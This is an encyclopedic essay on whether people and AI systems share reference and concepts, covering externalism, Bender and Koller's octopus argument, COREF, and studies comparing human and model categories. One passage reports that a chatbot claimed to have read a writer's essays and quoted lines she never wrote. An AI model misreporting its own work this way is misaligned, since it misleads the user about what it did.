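# Shared reference without shared concepts in communication between people and AI systems

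## What it is for a word to refer, for people and for AI systems

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. The name "Peano" stands for an Italian mathematician, and the general term "elm" stands for a kind of tree. Two speakers share reference when their uses of a word stand for the same thing. Philosophers have argued since Gottlob Frege's work in the 1890s about what else speakers must share to understand each other. The question became practical when people began to give AI systems instructions in ordinary language and rely on what the systems report back. A language model, a program trained to continue text, learns words quite differently from a child, so its users cannot assume that its internal way of distinguishing elms from other trees resembles their own.

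*Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (DeVault, Oved and Stone, 2006) describes COREF, a dialogue program that picks out shapes on a screen together with a human user. COREF applies the word "square" to any rectangle whose length divided by its width is at most 1 + ε, where ε is a tolerance for noisy measurement. A person who remembers some geometry goes by equal sides and right angles. If the screen shows only true squares and long thin rectangles, COREF and the person will apply the word to exactly the same objects, and neither will have any reason to suspect that their rules differ.

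In the session that DeVault and colleagues published, the screen showed a solid red rectangle that fell within COREF's tolerance for squares, and COREF called it a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF answered "no". After another exchange, the user objected that there was no square. COREF had no routine for such an objection and went on to describe "the square" as solid. The red rectangle is a mismatch, a case that one party applies a term to and the other does not.

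The screens on which the pair agree are more interesting. Is such agreement enough for people and AI systems to instruct and inform each other reliably? Does it last when new objects appear or one party starts using the word differently?

### Same things, different grounds

"Concept" is one of the terms needed to say what the two parties have in common, and it has two meanings. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, notes that philosophers have often treated concepts as abstract objects that exist apart from any mind, while the empirical sciences mostly take them to be learned mental representations. The psychological meaning suits a comparison of people with machines. In this sense, a concept is the representation a person or system uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. COREF's rule is a very simple example.

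The *extension* of a term is the set of things it actually applies to. Its *intension* is the condition that determines what it would apply to in any possible situation. Logicians often write the intension as a function *I* that takes a possible situation *w* and returns the set of things the term would apply to in *w*. If @ is the actual situation, the extension is *I*(@). Two terms can have the same extension in the actual situation but different extensions in other possible situations.

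W. V. Quine gave the standard example in 1951: "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Supposedly every animal with the one organ has the other, so the terms have the same extension. But a heart pumps and kidneys filter, and it is easy to describe a possible animal with the pump and without the filter. The terms would divide over that animal, so their intensions differ. (The "supposedly" deserves some weight. An insect has a heart of sorts and gets rid of waste through tubules that anatomists do not call kidneys. Quine's point survives, since it needs only the possibility that two terms coincide by accident.)

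Intension is still too coarse for some purposes. In plane geometry, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" pick out the same figures in every possible situation, yet a pupil can know that a triangle is equilateral and still have to work out that it is equiangular. Frege's own example was "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to the planet Venus. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a theory of meaning based only on reference could not easily explain why the two expressions convey different information. They differ in their *mode of presentation*, the way a speaker thinks of the thing referred to. Frege's notion of "sense" is one account of this.

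Since the 1970s, many philosophers have denied that a speaker's own concept settles what the speaker's word stands for. We would be assuming the view they deny if we said that COREF's rule is the intension of its word "square" and that the user's word has a different intension.

### How people refer to things they know little about

According to the description theory, a competent speaker associates a word with a set of properties, and the word refers to whatever uniquely has those properties. The theory has trouble explaining how people can refer to things they know little about or have false beliefs about. Hilary Putnam observed that many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech and know of no property that separates them. When such a speaker points at a tree and asks whether it is an elm, the question is still about elms. DeVault and colleagues add that a false belief doesn't change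 what the word refers to either. A man who is convinced that no elm grows taller than 30 metres still refers to elms when he says "elm", which is why his belief is wrong.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment (1975) responds to the objection that an ignorant speaker just has an incomplete concept, and that a complete one would determine what the word refers to. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, XYZ for short. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both associated the same look, taste and uses with the word "water", and nothing in their concepts distinguished the two liquids. Yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. As a test, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that people on Earth can truly say that Twin Earth has no water,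 and Twin Earthians can truly say that Earth has none. If so, speakers can have the same concept while their words refer to different things. The difference comes from something outside their heads, the liquid that their community has been calling "water" all along. This view is called externalism about reference. A critic might say that the word acquired its chemical meaning only when chemists analysed the liquid, but Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the chemists discovered something about water without changing what the word meant.

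A speaker who cannot recognise an elm can still use "elm" to refer to elms. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of the community can tell elms from beeches and the others use "elm" for whatever those experts use it for. Saul Kripke gave a related account of names. Someone first names a thing, in an event Kripke compared to a baptism, and others learn the name and pass it on. A use centuries later refers to that thing because a chain of uses leads back to it. Kripke also required each person who receives the name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, so when they call the aardvark "Napoleon" they are not referring to the emperor.

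Mandelkern and Linzen show how little a speaker needs to know about someone to refer to him. In their example, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this. His message is false because it is about Peano. The description theory would make it true, since everything substantive that Luke believes about "Peano" fits Gödel, who would therefore be the referent. Adding "the man whom his contemporaries called Peano" to the description would not solve the problem, since people might have started calling him Peano only later.

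So a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. For the same reason, knowing what someone's word refers to reveals very little about the concept behind it. Luke and a historian of logic refer to the same person when they say "Peano", but their concepts of him have almost nothing else in common.

### Whether a language model's words refer

If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled out Luke's sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone, though a passer-by might read the trail as a statement about someone. Mandelkern and Linzen take this comparison from Putnam and ask whether a language model is more like the ants or more like Luke.

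Luke differs from the ants because his word "Peano" has a history leading back to Peano, and the strings in a language model's training text have that history too. If the model counts as part of the community that uses the name, its "Peano" refers to Peano. One reason to group the model with the ants is that it has encountered only strings of symbols. It has never tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges. But Luke has never met Peano either and could not tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community. Membership may require an ability to draw the usual inferences, which they think poses no special problem, since language models are good at connections between words. It may also require something like the intention Kripke describes. They accept that a thin, unreflective version of that intention could be necessary, call models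 a hard case, and warn against requiring more of a program than of a small child.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already gone further in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They hold that existing theories of reference include features of human speakers that a general theory should leave out, and they drop the intention altogether. They propose that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer the name "Muhammad" as a counterexample. Millions of men have this name, but a model has one numerical code for it. Either no one man is the dominant source, or a famous boxer is, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it is giving a different Muhammad his credit score.

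The objection is less damaging than it looks. A word gets the same code each time it enters a model, but the attention mechanism then weights each word by its neighbours. The resulting representations separate a word's senses by context, as Durstewitz notes of text encoders built this way. A defender of Cappelen and Dever could look for the causal source of the representation in its context, although the principle as quoted includes no method for doing so.

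A more modest position treats the model as a copier. A photocopy of a book is about whatever the book is about, even though the photocopier has no thoughts. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) extends this idea to programs that generate text and tests it on very simple ones. A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand or so will in effect copy passages from its training text, and the copies inherit the passages' meaning. A program that draws single words at random still copies each word, but its output cannot inherit the "glue" that bound the words into a sentence. Modern models lie between these extremes, so inheritance is plausible for a name but harder to establish for a new sentence.

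The best-known argument on the other side is older than any of these. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about something outside language. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, listens for a long time, then cuts it and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it repeats a compliment that B used to send. Later, A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from two sticks, and the octopus cannot give useful help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on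 form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

This conflicts with externalism less than the two camps sometimes suppose. Bender and Koller ask whether a learner can acquire the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words stand in that relation. The octopus may know as little about coconuts as the ignorant speaker knows about elms, while the word it sends down the cable still refers to coconuts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a further question, whether the system has internal representations of things in the world at all.

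The octopus argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller say that meaning could conceivably be learned from data that tie words to something else, and many chatbots now take in images and learn from human ratings of their answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On their account, reference depends on whether training has selected internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), another reply to the octopus argument, cites evidence that systems trained separately on text and on images show similar structure, as do recordings of brain activity. This is good evidence that text carries a great deal of information about how things in the world relate to one another.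 It does not show which things the words stand for, because a pattern of relations can fit more than one set of objects.

Researchers in language technology are also divided on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of these researchers in which about half agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their own case on speakers' intentions. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nonetheless expect most people to judge that she said something false. They conclude that her intention selected the animal meaning of "bat", even though her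 hearers would choose the other one. A language model, they argue, has at most the aim of predicting the next piece of text, so nothing selects a meaning for its "bat" and its output is strictly meaningless. Readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, which is often useful because they learn true things that way.

They make the same argument against the copier. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. The statistics of the text would be the same, and so would the model, so they conclude that its outputs do not respond to meaning. Externalists can reply that speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are also the same inside, yet their words refer to different liquids. If that sameness doesn't keep the speakers' words from referring, it doesn't keep the model's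 words from referring either.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that the history of a word's use does not fully determine what it refers to. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since only H₂O was there. It does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every encounter with H₂O was also an encounter with oxygen, and the chain of uses leads back to both. Deferring to chemists does not obviously help, because what they accept as water depends on their purposes. A chemist who wants more water for a warm bath will accept ordinary water, but one who studies the effects of isotopes will not. Something else must select the referent, and in Kripke's account speakers' intentions partly do this. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require them, nothing in principle prevents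 models from referring, but he doubts that models have them.

The problem of water and oxygen arises for people as much as for AI systems. The usual solution is that whoever introduced the word "water" was thinking of a liquid, not one of its ingredients. Reference then seems to depend on the speaker's concept at least to fix what sort of thing is being named, though it may not depend on it for much else.

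Internalists think it is misguided to search for links between words and things. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy treat words as instructions to the mind, and hold that people understand one another because their private languages overlap enough. They grant that the causal story has some appeal for names and for terms such as "water", but argue that the history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to any particular thing, and that a language model has no location for its "here" to stand for. In their view, words like these need a speaker with a mind and a location. They conclude that neither models nor their words refer.

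They still want to be able to check what models produce. If "Peano taught in Bologna" is about no one until a reader interprets it, it can't be called false before then, and readers alone are responsible for its truth. They therefore appeal to *aboutness*. On their view, a model's summary of research on electrons is about electrons in the sense that the same claims from a human writer would be, so it can be assessed as true or false. For practical purposes, this preserves most of what an externalist wanted.

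On balance, the externalist case is reasonable for names and kind terms but weak for "here" and "now". It depends on how much of an intention a speaker must have, which nobody has settled even for people. If the case succeeded, it would also show less than one might hope. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that reference looks too thin if it is only a historical link from an output back to an object, and Luke's example supports this.

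### Reference as something a speaker keeps up

DeVault and colleagues started from the same cases but required more than a historical line. Their rule was not to deny meaning to a system on grounds that would also deny it to its users. By that rule, neither COREF's inaccurate definition nor its lack of experience with squares disqualifies it, because people who talk about elms have the same failings. They argue that COREF lacks *societal grounding*, the work of keeping one's use of a word in line with the community's.

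DeVault and colleagues' definition has two parts. An agent's internal symbol must get its meaning either from the agent's own perception of instances or from another speaker's use of a term. The agent must also stay committed to the symbol, which means taking it to stand for both what others mean and what the agent perceives, and reconciling new evidence with existing beliefs. Suppose a program assigns a probability of 0.93 to an elm being at most 30 metres tall, and a local expert confirms that a 32.7-metre tree is an elm. The program must then revise its estimate and retrain whatever it uses to recognise elms. COREF did nothing when it was told that there was no square on the screen. DeVault and colleagues sketch a better version that asks whether the solid shape is a square, is told that it isn't, and adjusts ε.

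If the rule is the meaning of the program's word "square", that adjustment replaced one meaning with another, and the program had never made a mistake. On the social account, the word meant square throughout, so the program had made errors that the user could correct, and the adjustment made it better at applying the word.

The demand for commitment may be too strong, though. A gardener who dismisses every correction about elms still seems to say false things about elms, and by DeVault and colleagues' own rule, a test he would fail cannot disqualify COREF. It is safer to treat responsiveness to correction as a reason to rely on a speaker, and to leave open whether reference requires it.

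Stone himself has since argued for a low threshold, though for a different question. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, ask only about the meaning of the sentences a chatbot produces, not whether the chatbot means anything by them. They argue that these sentences have their ordinary meanings under a theory of human language that needs no revision, and that this does not require the chatbot to have a mind or intentions. They point to people's complaints about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays, and it claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls the claim false and the quotations invented is already taking the words at their ordinary meaning.

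### Testing agreement without settling the dispute

Suppose that Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and a chatbot's "elm" means nothing. A forester can still show the chatbot and a colleague the same two hundred photographs and ask whether each one shows an elm. Their agreement is the share of photographs for which they give the same answer. Calculating it requires photographs and output that a person can read as "yes" or "no". The chatbot's answers need not express beliefs, and it need not have any intentions about elms. An externalist will call a high score evidence of shared extension, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can call it evidence that it is useful to pretend that the chatbot's words have meaning, but they have no reason to disagree about the score itself.

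The score covers only the photographs that someone chose to show, and it doesn't reveal the grounds for the answers, just as the screens without a near-square didn't reveal COREF's rule. It also measures agreement with a colleague who, like Putnam's ordinary speakers, may be unable to tell elms from beeches. If the colleague and the chatbot both take every beech for an elm, they will agree perfectly, and both will be wrong about what the word "elm" stands for. Detecting that error requires a third set of answers, from someone who can tell the trees apart.

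## How human and AI categories differ

Two people who use the same word do not have exactly the same concept, so a difference between a person and an AI system means little until we know how much people differ from one another, which psychologists have tried to measure.

### How far people share concepts

Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count the versions of an ordinary concept in a population in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target word, such as "finch", from a set of ten animals or ten American politicians. Participants saw all 36 pairs of the other nine words in the set and chose the member of each pair that was more similar to the target. For example, they chose whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

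People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so carelessness cannot explain most of the differences between them. Marti and colleagues counted the versions with a clustering method called the Chinese restaurant process, in which participants enter an imaginary restaurant one by one and each table stands for one version. When *n* people are seated, the next joins a table of *x* people with probability *x*/(*n* + θ) and starts a new table with probability θ/(*n* + θ). They set θ to 1, which favours a small number of tables. The method balances this against how closely the answers at each table match, allowing for the 12% of the time that people contradict themselves.

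With up to 100 people per word, the method produced 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample misses rare versions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, it adds about *f*₁²/2*f*₂ to the count, where *f*₁ is the number of clusters with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If a sample had ten clusters, four with one member and two with two members, the estimate would be 10 + 16/4 = 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same cluster for the animals and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians.

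A second experiment produced similar numbers with a different method. A thousand people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to a given animal or politician. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

People were mostly unaware of this variety. They expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or close to 80%. Their estimates rose only when agreement was very high.

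Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The range is puzzling because random pairs answering a two-way question match about half the time when opinion splits evenly, and more often when it doesn't. An average of 33% therefore can't be a plain rate of matching answers. The main result, the clustering, does not depend on this number.

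The depth of these differences is less clear. Someone thinking of ancestry will judge a penguin more like a finch than like a seal, and someone thinking of habitat may judge the opposite, though both know the same facts about penguins. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity depends on which features people compare, but argue that different answers still indicate some underlying difference. That seems right, but they never asked anyone to pick out the finches in an aviary, and people with ten different concepts of "finch" could all pick out the same birds.

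### What a definition reveals about use

Working with Denis Buehler, Durstewitz asked people directly what they meant. In spring 2026, 125 participants wrote short definitions of a plant, a flower, a rose, clothing, a jacket, a blazer, a game, a board game and chess. A sentence encoder, a program that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turned each definition into a vector **v** of length 1. The dissimilarity between the definitions of persons *i* and *j* is then

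δᵢⱼ = (1 − **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ)/2,

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For each concept, Durstewitz and Buehler split this quantity into parts:

δᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + aⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here α is the average dissimilarity between two people, aᵢ is how far person *i* tends to be from everyone else, and εᵢⱼ is what remains for that pair. *Sharedness* is 1 − α. *Idiosyncrasy* is the share of the variation that comes from individual people, 2τ²/(2τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the a terms and σ² is the variance of the ε terms.

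Sharedness ran from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". The scale depends on the encoder, so these numbers are useful for ranking concepts but do not mean that 79% of people share a concept of a plant. Idiosyncrasy ran from 0.646 for "game" to 0.725 for "jacket", so some people's definitions were reliably further from the rest than other people's were. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as evidence that each person has a stable concept of their own. But each participant defined each word only once. An oddly phrased definition would also be far from the others and raise the score, even if the same person wrote an ordinary one the next day.

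They also tested whether a person's definition of a word predicts how they use it. Participants saw pairs of descriptions and chose the one that better matched their own understanding of the word. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a wild forest and a small ornamental orchid in a pot. The predicted choice was the description whose vector was closer to that of the person's own definition. This prediction was correct 63.0% of the time, while guessing would give 50% and people repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time. Using another participant's definition worked almost as well, at 60.6%. By the published counts, ignoring the definitions and always picking the more popular description would have been right about 72% of the time, though this requires information about popularity that the encoder didn't have. Still, a person's own definition adds little to a prediction that could be made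 for anyone.

The method may explain some of the weakness, because people leave out of definitions what seems too obvious to mention, and an encoder loses some of what they include. But Durstewitz and Buehler note that psychologists have struggled for years to find a strong link between the properties people give for a concept and the things they count as examples of it. James Hampton, one of those psychologists, called the failure to find one "a disturbing null result".

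The figure of 0.630 measures how well a word's stated meaning predicts which examples seem typical, not how well it predicts which things the word applies to. Someone who picks the oak as the more typical plant does not deny that the orchid is a plant too. The figure does suggest that a colleague's definition of a word is a poor guide to how he will use it.

### Differences that leave the extension alone

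Categories can differ in their boundaries, their typical members and their relations to other categories. Only some of these differences affect what a word applies to.

Suppose two speakers score every animal on how good an example of a bird it is, and call it a bird if the score is above 0.5. One gives a robin 0.9 and a penguin 0.6. The other, who has spent years in Antarctica, gives the robin 0.7 and the penguin 0.9. Both give a bat 0.2. They disagree about whether the robin or the penguin is more typical, but they both count both as birds and exclude the bat. Speakers can therefore differ a good deal about typicality while the word's extension, the set of things it applies to, stays the same.

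Extensions determine whether one category includes, overlaps with or excludes another, but not how similar the two are. If two speakers agree on the extensions of "robin" and "bird", they must also agree that all robins are birds. But they could agree on which animals are dolphins, salmon and seals and still disagree about whether a dolphin is more like a salmon or a seal. The differences that Marti and colleagues found by asking for similarity judgments are of this kind.

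Two speakers who draw a category's boundary differently usually give the word different extensions (the sets of things it applies to), at least if each speaker's own sorting determines the extension. The extensions are the same if no actual object falls between the two boundaries, as with COREF's and its user's rules for "square" in a world without near-squares. On an externalist view, a speaker's sorting does not always determine the extension. A man who counts beeches as elms has put the boundary in the wrong place, but his word "elm" still applies only to elms.

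### How people and models judge similarity

To compare people with models, researchers need a task that both can do, such as rating how similar two things are. But people differ in how they use rating scales, so many researchers prefer the odd-one-out task, in which the participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. *VICE* (2022), a paper on deriving concepts from such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who groups the suit and the car as manufactured things would pick the flamingo.

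A widely used collection of 1,854 objects makes more than a billion triplets. Researchers collect people's choices for a small fraction of these and fit a short list of numbers for each object, so that the pair people put together tends to have the largest dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66 numbers per object, fitted to 4.7 million human choices. Many of the 66 dimensions are easy to interpret, such as being red, being round or having to do with animals.

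Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied the method to AI systems. They collected 4.7 million choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also take in images, and again derived 66 dimensions. These dimensions were also interpretable, grouped objects by meaning much as people do, and matched patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models came closer to human choices than the language models did. Du and colleagues say that the models' representations are not identical to human ones. Where a model's dimension has no existing name, some researchers want to invent a word for it.

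No model can match every human choice, since people disagree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the agreement between people to estimate that the best possible score is about 67.7%, while guessing would score 33.3%. Representations taken from language models scored below that ceiling. Because the ceiling is well below 100%, a model that matched 60% of human choices would have covered more than three-quarters of the distance between guessing and the best possible score.

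Agreement also depends on what the question is about. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, 18 people and the model GPT-4o compared pictures of a single shape in 32 materials, three at a time. Their answers matched on 47% of the triplets. The overlap wasn't random, since both treated the same six pictures as rather unlike the rest. But a model that does well with objects and animals may do less well with gloss and texture.

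An earlier and more basic doubt was whether a model has a stable category structure at all. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring how people and GPT-3 relate things: lists of features, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. The three methods gave similar results for people, but GPT-3's results varied with the method, and the structure based on its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half the variation in the human data. If a model's categories change with the form of the question, it is unclear what a user is comparing their own categories with.

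Later studies found closer agreement between people and models. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had newer models rate pairs of natural objects, the method that had gone badly with GPT-3. The main dimensions behind the ratings corresponded closely to those of human perception. Both the models and the objects were different, so this is not a direct retest. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models built on language models best accounted for how people judge similarity, across both images and words. Some researchers argue that we should expect capable systems to converge in this way.

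However, good agreement on triplets is weak evidence of agreement on category boundaries, because picking a flamingo as the odd one out doesn't require deciding what counts as a car.

### Where boundaries fall and which members are typical

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined both category boundaries and typicality in the same models. They used three psychological studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how well items fit a category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the internal vectors for these words from more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories.

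*Adjusted mutual information* measures the match between the groups and the human categories. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input and rose to about 0.55 at the best internal layer. BERT-large, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.60. So the models' categories broadly resemble human ones, but the resemblance does not come from model size.

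The human lists are an awkward standard for category boundaries, though. They include a bat as a poor example of a bird and a Band-Aid as a poor example of clothing, so a model would have to group the bat with the robins to get a perfect score. Some of the 0.45 shortfall may come from models correctly leaving such items out.

Shani and colleagues tested whether models capture typicality by measuring how close each item's vector lay to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlating this closeness with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The internal layers that best separated the categories preserved typicality less well than the input vectors did. This fits the toy example of the two bird-watchers, in which a speaker can identify which animals are birds but misjudge how typical each one is.

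These low correlations may not show how a model would use a word, because they are based on distances between internal vectors and not on the model's answers. The distances at one layer could fail to reflect typicality even if the model's answers correctly ranked a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues had to leave out commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Claude. Du and colleagues used models' answers instead and found a closer resemblance to people, although on a different task.

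Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress their categories at the expense of meaning while people keep useful detail. They base it on a score with two parts,

ℒ = *I*(*X*;*C*) + β*D*.

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is; for ten groups of equal size it is log₂10, or about 3.3. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that distance counts. A lower score means a more economical set of categories. The models' groups scored lower than the human ones, but k-means works by making *D* small, whereas nobody designed the human categories to be compact in a model's vector space. The human categories would probably score worse however people represent concepts, so the conclusion needs better support.

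A comparison of two languages gives clearer evidence of a boundary difference. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, describe a person who has never skied but has learned about skiing from textbooks and videos. Only 19% of English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers answering in Japanese. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well artificially, without training. In this case, 79% of English speakers said the person knows how to sing, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

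The two results go in opposite directions, so a general tendency to be generous or strict with the word "know" cannot explain them. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that "know how" and its usual Japanese translation have different extensions, unless most speakers of one language are wrong about their own word. Their argument is persuasive for these cases.

When they put such cases to multilingual chatbots in both languages, the answers were inconsistent and differed between chatbots. It isn't obvious what the correct answers would be. If a chatbot follows ordinary usage in each language, it will say in Japanese that the reader of ski manuals knows how to ski and deny it in English. If it gives the same answer in both, it will disagree with most speakers of at least one language.

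### One system and many speakers

Marti and colleagues found many versions of a concept in a population. A chatbot may serve millions of people with something closer to one version, and in 2024 there was evidence that training reduces the variety further. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied five pairs of small, open 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had received alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to preferences expressed by people or by another AI system.

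Murthy and colleagues needed to distinguish real differences between individuals from inconsistency within each individual. In one task, people and models twice named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. If answers vary more between people than between one person's two attempts, the individuals really differ; if they vary equally, everyone could share the same vague associations. The gap between these two amounts of variation averaged 15.82 in the human data. To simulate a population, Murthy and colleagues made the models' output more random or gave them personas with an age, a home town and an occupation, but no model came near the human figure. Unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia increased variety more than the personas did.

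Alignment training reduced the gap further by about 0.5, which is small next to 15.82. Two of the unaligned models gave so many unusable answers to the colour questions that only three complete pairs remained. In a second task, which repeated the animal and politician questions of Marti and colleagues, the aligned models again tended to show less variety than the unaligned ones, though a pair built on Google's Gemma was a partial exception. A few unaligned models reached the human level on this task. Alignment training seems to have somewhat reduced variety in these models, most of which already lacked it.

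Durstewitz has since examined a larger commercial system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. He chose 25 socially sensitive words on topics such as violence, discrimination and mental health, and asked the model 20 times for the first three words that each brought to mind. He compared its responses with those of people who had done the same task for a large public dataset. For 22 of the 25 words, the model was closer to the average person than people were to one another. It was further away only for "suicide".

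A system that gives the most common associations will seem closer to everyone, because a point in the middle of a cloud is closer to the other points, on average, than those points are to each other. The distances between people's responses also varied about 3.4 times as much as those between the model's own. But this compares many people with one system asked repeatedly, and one person asked 20 times would presumably repeat themselves too. The comparison also lacked the check on individual consistency that Murthy and colleagues had used. Durstewitz suggests that training on human preferences may have pulled the model towards the average, but he tested only the finished model, so his data cannot confirm this.

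An average concept is probably convenient for most users, since it is likely to be closer to their own than a stranger's would be. It suits someone with an unusual concept less well. They would occasionally meet another person who shares it, but they can ask the same chatbot many times and get much the same majority view.

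## Why shared reference may be enough to communicate

A forester and a chatbot with different concepts of an elm can still exchange true reports about elms if "elm" refers to the same trees when either of them uses it. Philosophers developed this argument in a dispute about science. In 1962, the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each argued that scientists with rival theories use the same words with different meanings. Their critics replied that such scientists can still contradict each other, as long as their words refer to the same things.

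### Theories without a common measure

Kuhn ran into the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when passages in Aristotle's physics seemed like nonsense to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, they made sense once he understood a few central words differently. Aristotle's word for "motion", for example, covered growth and decay as well as change of place. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn reported the same experience with texts by Newton, Volta, Bohr and Planck.

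Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories *incommensurable*, a term from Greek mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he and Feyerabend had both claimed that when words such as "force" or "element" change meaning from one theory to another, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

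Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, reconstructs the reasoning. Kuhn and Feyerabend rejected the empiricists' hope that words for what we observe, such as "red" and "smooth", would keep their meanings whatever theory a scientist held. In their view, even these words get their meanings from the theory that scientists use to describe and explain what they see, so a new theory brings new meanings. If the change is thorough enough, no sentence in one theory means the same as any sentence in the other, and translation fails. A follower of one theory then can't assert or deny anything that a follower of the other asserts. The two could not even agree on a crucial experiment, a test for which their theories predict different results, because they would have no common language for stating the predictions.

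The same reasoning would cause problems far outside science. Marti and colleagues found many versions of the concept behind even a common noun. If each version gave the noun a different meaning, and people needed the same meaning to disagree, two people with different concepts of a finch could not disagree about what finches eat. Sankey mentions a related difficulty for Kuhn and Feyerabend, which is that it is hard to see what makes two theories rivals if they have no meanings in common.

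### Scheffler's reply

Israel Scheffler used Frege's distinction between sense and reference to answer them in his 1967 book *Science and Subjectivity*. Sankey illustrates the reply with Frege's example. One person claims that the Evening Star is a star, and another claims that the Morning Star is a planet. They attach different senses to the two names, and perhaps neither knows that both names refer to Venus. But Venus can't be both a star and a planet, so they can't both be right.

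The argument has four steps:

1. Two speakers' words can refer to the same thing even if the speakers attach different senses to them.
2. Whether a claim is true depends on what its words refer to and on what those things are like.
3. So one speaker's claim can contradict or support another's even if their words differ in sense.
4. So people with rival theories can compare their claims wherever their words refer to the same things.

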